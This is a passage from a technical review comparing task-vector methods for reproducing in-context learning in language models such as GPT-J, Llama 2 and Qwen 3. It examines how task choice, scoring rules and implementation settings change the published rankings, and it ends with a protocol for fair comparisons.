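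Other results for GPT-J on the same six word tasks show how much the details matter. The second and third rows come from Jorgensen and colleagues' work on mean-centring, and the last averages Li and colleagues' scores on these tasks.

| Version of the last-token vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw average, added, in the original comparison | 9.5% |
| Raw average, added at layer 15 | 29.2% |
| Centred average, added at layer 15 | 45.7% |
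| State from one prompt, overwriting at a layer tuned for each task | 39.5% |

Li and colleagues got 53.0% from function vectors on these tasks, close to the original 57.5%. The function vector's lead in GPT-J shrinks from 48 points to 13.5, almost entirely because the last-token vector improves. The layer and the subtraction clearly account for much of the improvement, but the contribution of overwriting is an inference, since Li and colleagues changed the operation and the layer together.

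Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answers correctly with demonstrations. They applied this filter to both methods, and it had little effect on the function vector's accuracy, so it is not the explanation.

### How the choice of tasks reverses the order

Li and colleagues tested twelve tasks, including the six that Todd and colleagues used, and put six of the twelve in their main table. Two tasks, antonyms and English-to-French translation, are in both groups of six. Each cell gives the last-token vector's accuracy, then the function vector's.

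| Tasks | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' main six | 35.6% / 24.4% | 53.7% / 22.8% |
| Todd and colleagues' six | 39.5% / 53.0% | 82.6% / 67.9% |
| All twelve | 41.4% / 37.4% | 69.4% / 44.7% |

The best-established reason for the disagreement is the choice of tasks. In GPT-J, which method scores higher depends on which six tasks one averages, even with the same model and experimenters. Most of the function vector's shortfall comes from facts about people. In Llama 2 7B, it named the right occupation 0.1% of the time and the right sport 1.4% of the time, while the last-token vector reached 27.9% and 86.9%. Todd and colleagues had also found that function vectors hardly helped GPT-J name an athlete's sport. Perhaps choosing the heads with the largest average effect over many tasks leaves out some that these tasks need.

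The choice of tasks explains only part of the last-token vector's lead in Llama 2 7B. Switching to Todd and colleagues' six tasks cuts the lead from 31 points to 15. The rest must come from the model or from the way Li and colleagues built the function vector.

The tie in Llama 3.1 8B is between scores averaged over three word tasks and four classification tasks, so each method may be better on different tasks.

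Brumley and colleagues found a similar split, with function vectors better at lookups and in-context vectors better at changing behavior. An average over both kinds of task would mostly reflect how many of each the researchers included.

### How researchers rebuild the function vector

Function vectors have many settings, and no two groups used the same ones.

| Study | Heads | Prompts averaged | Injection layer |
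|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | 10 in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B | 100 | About a third of the way through |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | Not stated | "A specific layer" |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 | One for every test query | Layer 16 of 32 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 10 | 20 trials | Tuned on 32 labeled examples |

Li and colleagues describe the function vector as the average of the ten heads' outputs, whereas Todd and colleagues sum them. If Li and colleagues' code also averaged the outputs, the injected vector was a tenth of its proper length. Such a weak vector would be unlikely to reach 53.0% in GPT-J, so the code probably sums the outputs and the description is imprecise. Using only ten heads in Llama 2 7B, half the original number, is more likely to have hurt the function vector's performance, though nobody has tested how much this matters in that model.

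Yang and colleagues used 100 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, five times as many as Todd and colleagues used in Llama 2 7B, which has the same number of heads. Extra heads can add noise. They also used layer 16, which is later than the original recipe suggests. However, they averaged over prompts that contained the test queries, which may have helped slightly. The net effect of these choices is unknown.

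Other methods also do worse when they are changed in similar ways. In an additional test, Yang and colleagues compared learned vectors with state vectors and implicit in-context learning on film reviews, using Llama 2 7B. They injected all three at one layer at a time, and the learned vector performed best at every layer. However, implicit in-context learning works much better when it acts at all layers, which this test did not allow.

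### Whether any word counts as an answer

In the three studies that disagree, the correct answer had to be the model's most likely word out of its entire vocabulary. Kwon and colleagues, and Li and colleagues in their work on implicit in-context learning, compared only the permitted labels.

Scoring over only the task's labels measures whether a vector helps the model choose between them, while a score over all words also depends on how likely the vector makes the labels. Suppose that after a favorable review the model gives "great" a probability of 0.50, "positive" 0.04 and "negative" 0.02, and that a vector raises "positive" to 0.60 and "negative" to 0.30. When all words are scored, the vector has corrected a wrong answer, because the top word changes from "great" to "positive". When only the two labels are scored, the vector has made no difference, because the model already preferred "positive"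 by two to one and still does.

News classification in Llama 2 7B illustrates the difference.

| Words compared | Query alone | Last-token vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire vocabulary (Li and colleagues) | 0.0% | 47.8% | 57.7% |
| Four labels (Kwon and colleagues) | 72.4% | 76.7% | 71.6% |

The function vector scores 10 points higher under one scoring rule and 5 points lower under the other. The difference in scoring probably explains the reversal, because a function vector that mainly made the model answer with a news topic would produce this pattern. This explanation is unproven, since the two groups also used different templates and numbers of demonstrations.

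### Nine classification tasks on Llama 2 7B

Li and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison on a single model in their work on implicit in-context learning. They scored over the labels and usually used five demonstrations per class.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query alone | 58.1% |
| In-context vector | 64.4% |
| Last-token vector | 66.2% |
| Implicit in-context learning | 75.1% |
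| Few-shot prompt | 76.4% |

Implicit in-context learning averages only 1.3 points below the few-shot prompt, largely because of one dataset, where the task is to separate subjective from objective sentences. The few-shot prompt scored 52.6% on it, close to guessing, and implicit in-context learning scored 73.8%. Without this dataset, the prompt averages 79.3% and implicit in-context learning 75.3%, a gap of 4 points.

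The in-context vector and the last-token vector are only 2 points apart in average accuracy, but the in-context vector was more accurate on all four datasets about sentiment or emotion, by 2 to 8 points. The last-token vector was more accurate on the other five, including by 16 points on encyclopedia entries. This fits the idea that paired differences capture a general change in tone better than a choice among many topics, although the smaller gaps could be noise.

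### Results on newer models

Kwon and colleagues ran the methods on eight of the same nine datasets with 30 demonstrations, in models up to Qwen 3 8B (2025). The state vectors are averaged, without momentum, and implicit in-context learning uses trained scalars. For implicit in-context learning in Qwen 3 8B, Kwon and colleagues print a mean of 72.1%, but the eight scores they published average 74.0%, so the table gives 74.0%.

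| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 60.4% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| Function vector | 61.5% | 60.0% | 66.8% | 58.9% | 71.3% |
| Last-token vector | 65.8% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| State vector | 68.3% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 69.8% | 76.0% |
| Implicit in-context learning | 77.3% | 80.5% | 71.8% | 68.8% | 74.0% |
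| Linear-map task vector | 71.2% | 79.5% | 75.5% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Few-shot prompt | 75.9% | 83.0% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 85.8% |

Function vectors raise accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points over the query alone, while last-token vectors raise it by 5 to 11. Most of the function-vector gain in Llama 3.1 8B comes from one dataset, question types, where accuracy rose from 49% to 69%. Function vectors may do better with more heads, and the scoring rule does not measure whether they make the labels more likely.

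The linear map has the best average in the three newer models, but it can lower accuracy on individual datasets. In Qwen 3 8B, it raised accuracy on subjective sentences from 66% to 90% but lowered accuracy on one set of film reviews from 92% to 87%. The last-token vector left the film-review score unchanged.

Kwon and colleagues also varied the data in their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. In the last row, all the methods get the same 256 training queries, and all but the linear map also get the labels.

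| Data | Function vector | Last-token vector | State vector | Linear map | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations | 66.3% | 70.0% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| 30 demonstrations | 66.8% | 70.8% | 70.4% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| 50 demonstrations | 66.7% | 69.4% | 69.6% | 77.1% | 85.0% |
| 30 demonstrations, shared queries | 67.0% | 72.3% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 82.7% |

Sharing the queries reduces the linear map's lead over the next-best method from 4.7 points to 2.9, so unequal data explains some, but not most, of its advantage. The linear map is also the only vector that clearly improves with more demonstrations. These runs included implicit in-context learning only with untrained scalars, so they do not test it fairly.

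Kwon and colleagues compared the linear map with LoRA fine-tuning trained to imitate the few-shot hidden states. LoRA was less accurate with 10 demonstrations but more accurate with 30 or 50, and it took about three times as long to fit.

A test on numerical answers reversed part of the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B had to predict the output y for a new input x, using 30 example pairs of x and y. Each x consists of six numbers. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better. In the linear task, y = w · x. In the other task, y is a weighted sum of 100 linear functions of x, each with its negative values set to zero.

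| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token vector | 5.97 | 4.05 |
| State vector | 5.35 | 3.80 |
| Function vector | 5.23 | 3.63 |
| Linear map | 5.13 | 3.45 |
| Few-shot prompt | 3.97 | 3.33 |
| Always answering 0 (expected error) | 6.00 | 3.00 |

The function vector now beats the last-token and state vectors, but some of the scores in the table are no better than those from answering 0 every time. The last row gives the average squared error of always answering 0, which follows from how Kwon and colleagues sampled the problems. In the linear task, w and x each contain six independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so y² averages 6. In the nonlinear task, it averages 3. The last-token vector is no better than this baseline on the linear task, and even the few-shot prompt is worse than the baseline on the nonlinear task.

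### Measuring the distance from the few-shot prompt

Accuracy shows whether a vector works, but not whether it reproduces the effect of the demonstrations. For this, Kwon and colleagues compare the probabilities of the permitted labels under the few-shot prompt and under the vector:

d = average over queries of Σ_c P_prompt(c) ln [P_prompt(c) / P_vector(c)]

The sum runs over the labels c, and P_prompt and P_vector are the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 over those labels. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the probabilities match.

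Suppose the prompt gives two labels probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and the vector gives (0.6, 0.4). Then

d = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.230 − 0.139 ≈ 0.09 nats

The calculation needs no correct answers, so it could help choose a layer or a strength when labeled examples are scarce.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether lower divergence goes with higher accuracy. They drew 20 sets of demonstrations for each combination of four datasets, two models and four extraction methods. Divergence and accuracy were negatively correlated throughout, and most of the coefficients were stronger than −0.6. A correlation of −0.6 means that divergence accounts for 36% of the variation in accuracy, so it is useful but only a partial guide.

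These correlations compare different demonstrations within one method. They show that the divergence can identify a good set of demonstrations, but not whether it can rank methods. Llama 3.1 8B provides some evidence that it can, since the constant vector, which was much less accurate than the linear map, also had a much higher average divergence (0.694 compared with 0.147). The ranking does not always match accuracy, however. The linear map had the lowest divergence on all eight datasets, but implicit in-context learning was slightly more accurate on SST-2, a set of film reviews.

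Part of the mismatch is unavoidable because a divergence can be harmless or even helpful. In the example above, both distributions favor the first label, so the answer is the same despite a divergence of 0.09. If the prompt gives (0.4, 0.6) and the vector gives (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is slightly smaller, at 0.08, but the answer changes. If the first label is correct, the vector corrects a mistake, but the metric still penalizes it.

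The metric also leaves out all words other than the labels. Suppose a model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 and gives the remaining 0.90 to irrelevant words. Rescaling turns the label probabilities into (0.8, 0.2), which matches the prompt in the first example perfectly, even though the model would usually produce an irrelevant word. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary would reveal the problem.

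Kwon and colleagues prove that the divergence cannot exceed a constant times the typical distance between the final hidden states under the prompt and under the vector. Bringing the states close together therefore guarantees similar probabilities. But states that are far apart can also give identical predictions, because the label probabilities depend on only a few directions of the hidden state, and on just one when there are two labels.

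### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. **Give every method the same labeled examples.** The budget should include those used for choosing heads, layers and strengths. If some methods also use unlabeled queries, as the linear map does, the others should at least have access to them.

2. **Reproduce a published result first.** For function vectors, this could be the 57.5% in GPT-J. A reimplementation that falls far short probably has a wrong setting. The number of heads also needs tuning in a new model, since ten heads are a much smaller share of Llama 3.1 8B than of GPT-J.

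3. **Tune on separate data, with equal effort.** If one method gets its best layer and another a fixed one, the comparison partly measures the tuning. Each method should also keep its intended form, such as injection at all layers for implicit in-context learning.

4. **Include simple baselines.** These are the query alone, the few-shot prompt, and a constant answer such as the most common label or zero. Without them, a high accuracy or a low error may look like an achievement when it isn't.

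5. **Inject control vectors.** A random vector of the same length shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect. It is a weak control by itself, because a random vector can do great harm. Used in place of the context vector, one brought accuracy close to guessing on most of Li and colleagues' datasets. A vector from another task with the same labels, and one from demonstrations with shuffled labels, are harder to beat.

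6. **Score answers in two ways.** One score is the share of answers that are correct, and the other is the share that are at least of the right kind. For capitals, the second would count any capital city.

The controls and the two scores work best together. For a sentiment task with two equally common labels, they might give these invented results:

| Injected vector | Correct label | Either label |
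|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| Random | 4% | 8% |
| Another task with the same labels | 48% | 96% |
| Same task, shuffled labels | 50% | 97% |
| Task vector being tested | 85% | 98% |

The tested vector adds 80 points, but the vector from another task adds 43 by making the model answer with one of the labels. Only the remaining 37 points or so are evidence that the tested vector helps the model apply the labels correctly. If the shuffled vector had also reached 85%, the pairing of reviews and labels in the demonstrations would not have mattered, and the model might have been using what it already knew about sentiment.

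7. **Run several seeds and compare the methods on each one.** On landmarks in Llama 2 7B, where the last-token vector's accuracy varied so widely, it led the function vector by an average of 25 points over Li and colleagues' five seeds. If the runs were independent, this lead would have a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Using the same demonstrations for both methods and averaging the differences within each seed would usually give a more precise answer.

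8. **Report each task separately.** The average is useful only alongside the individual results, because adding or removing a few tasks can change the winner.

9. **Read longer outputs.** A vector can produce the right word and still disrupt the sentence. With a state vector for English-to-French translation, Llama 2 7B answered a question about the meaning of "biography" with "It is biographie." An exact-match score would count this as a success. Fluency needs its own rating, along with checks for repetition and for whether the text still responds to the prompt.

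Longer outputs can also expose failures that a one-word test cannot detect. When Kwon and colleagues fitted a linear map at the first word of the answer and then applied it at every word, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell to 1.6%, from 22.3% without a vector. Applying the map only at the first word did little harm.
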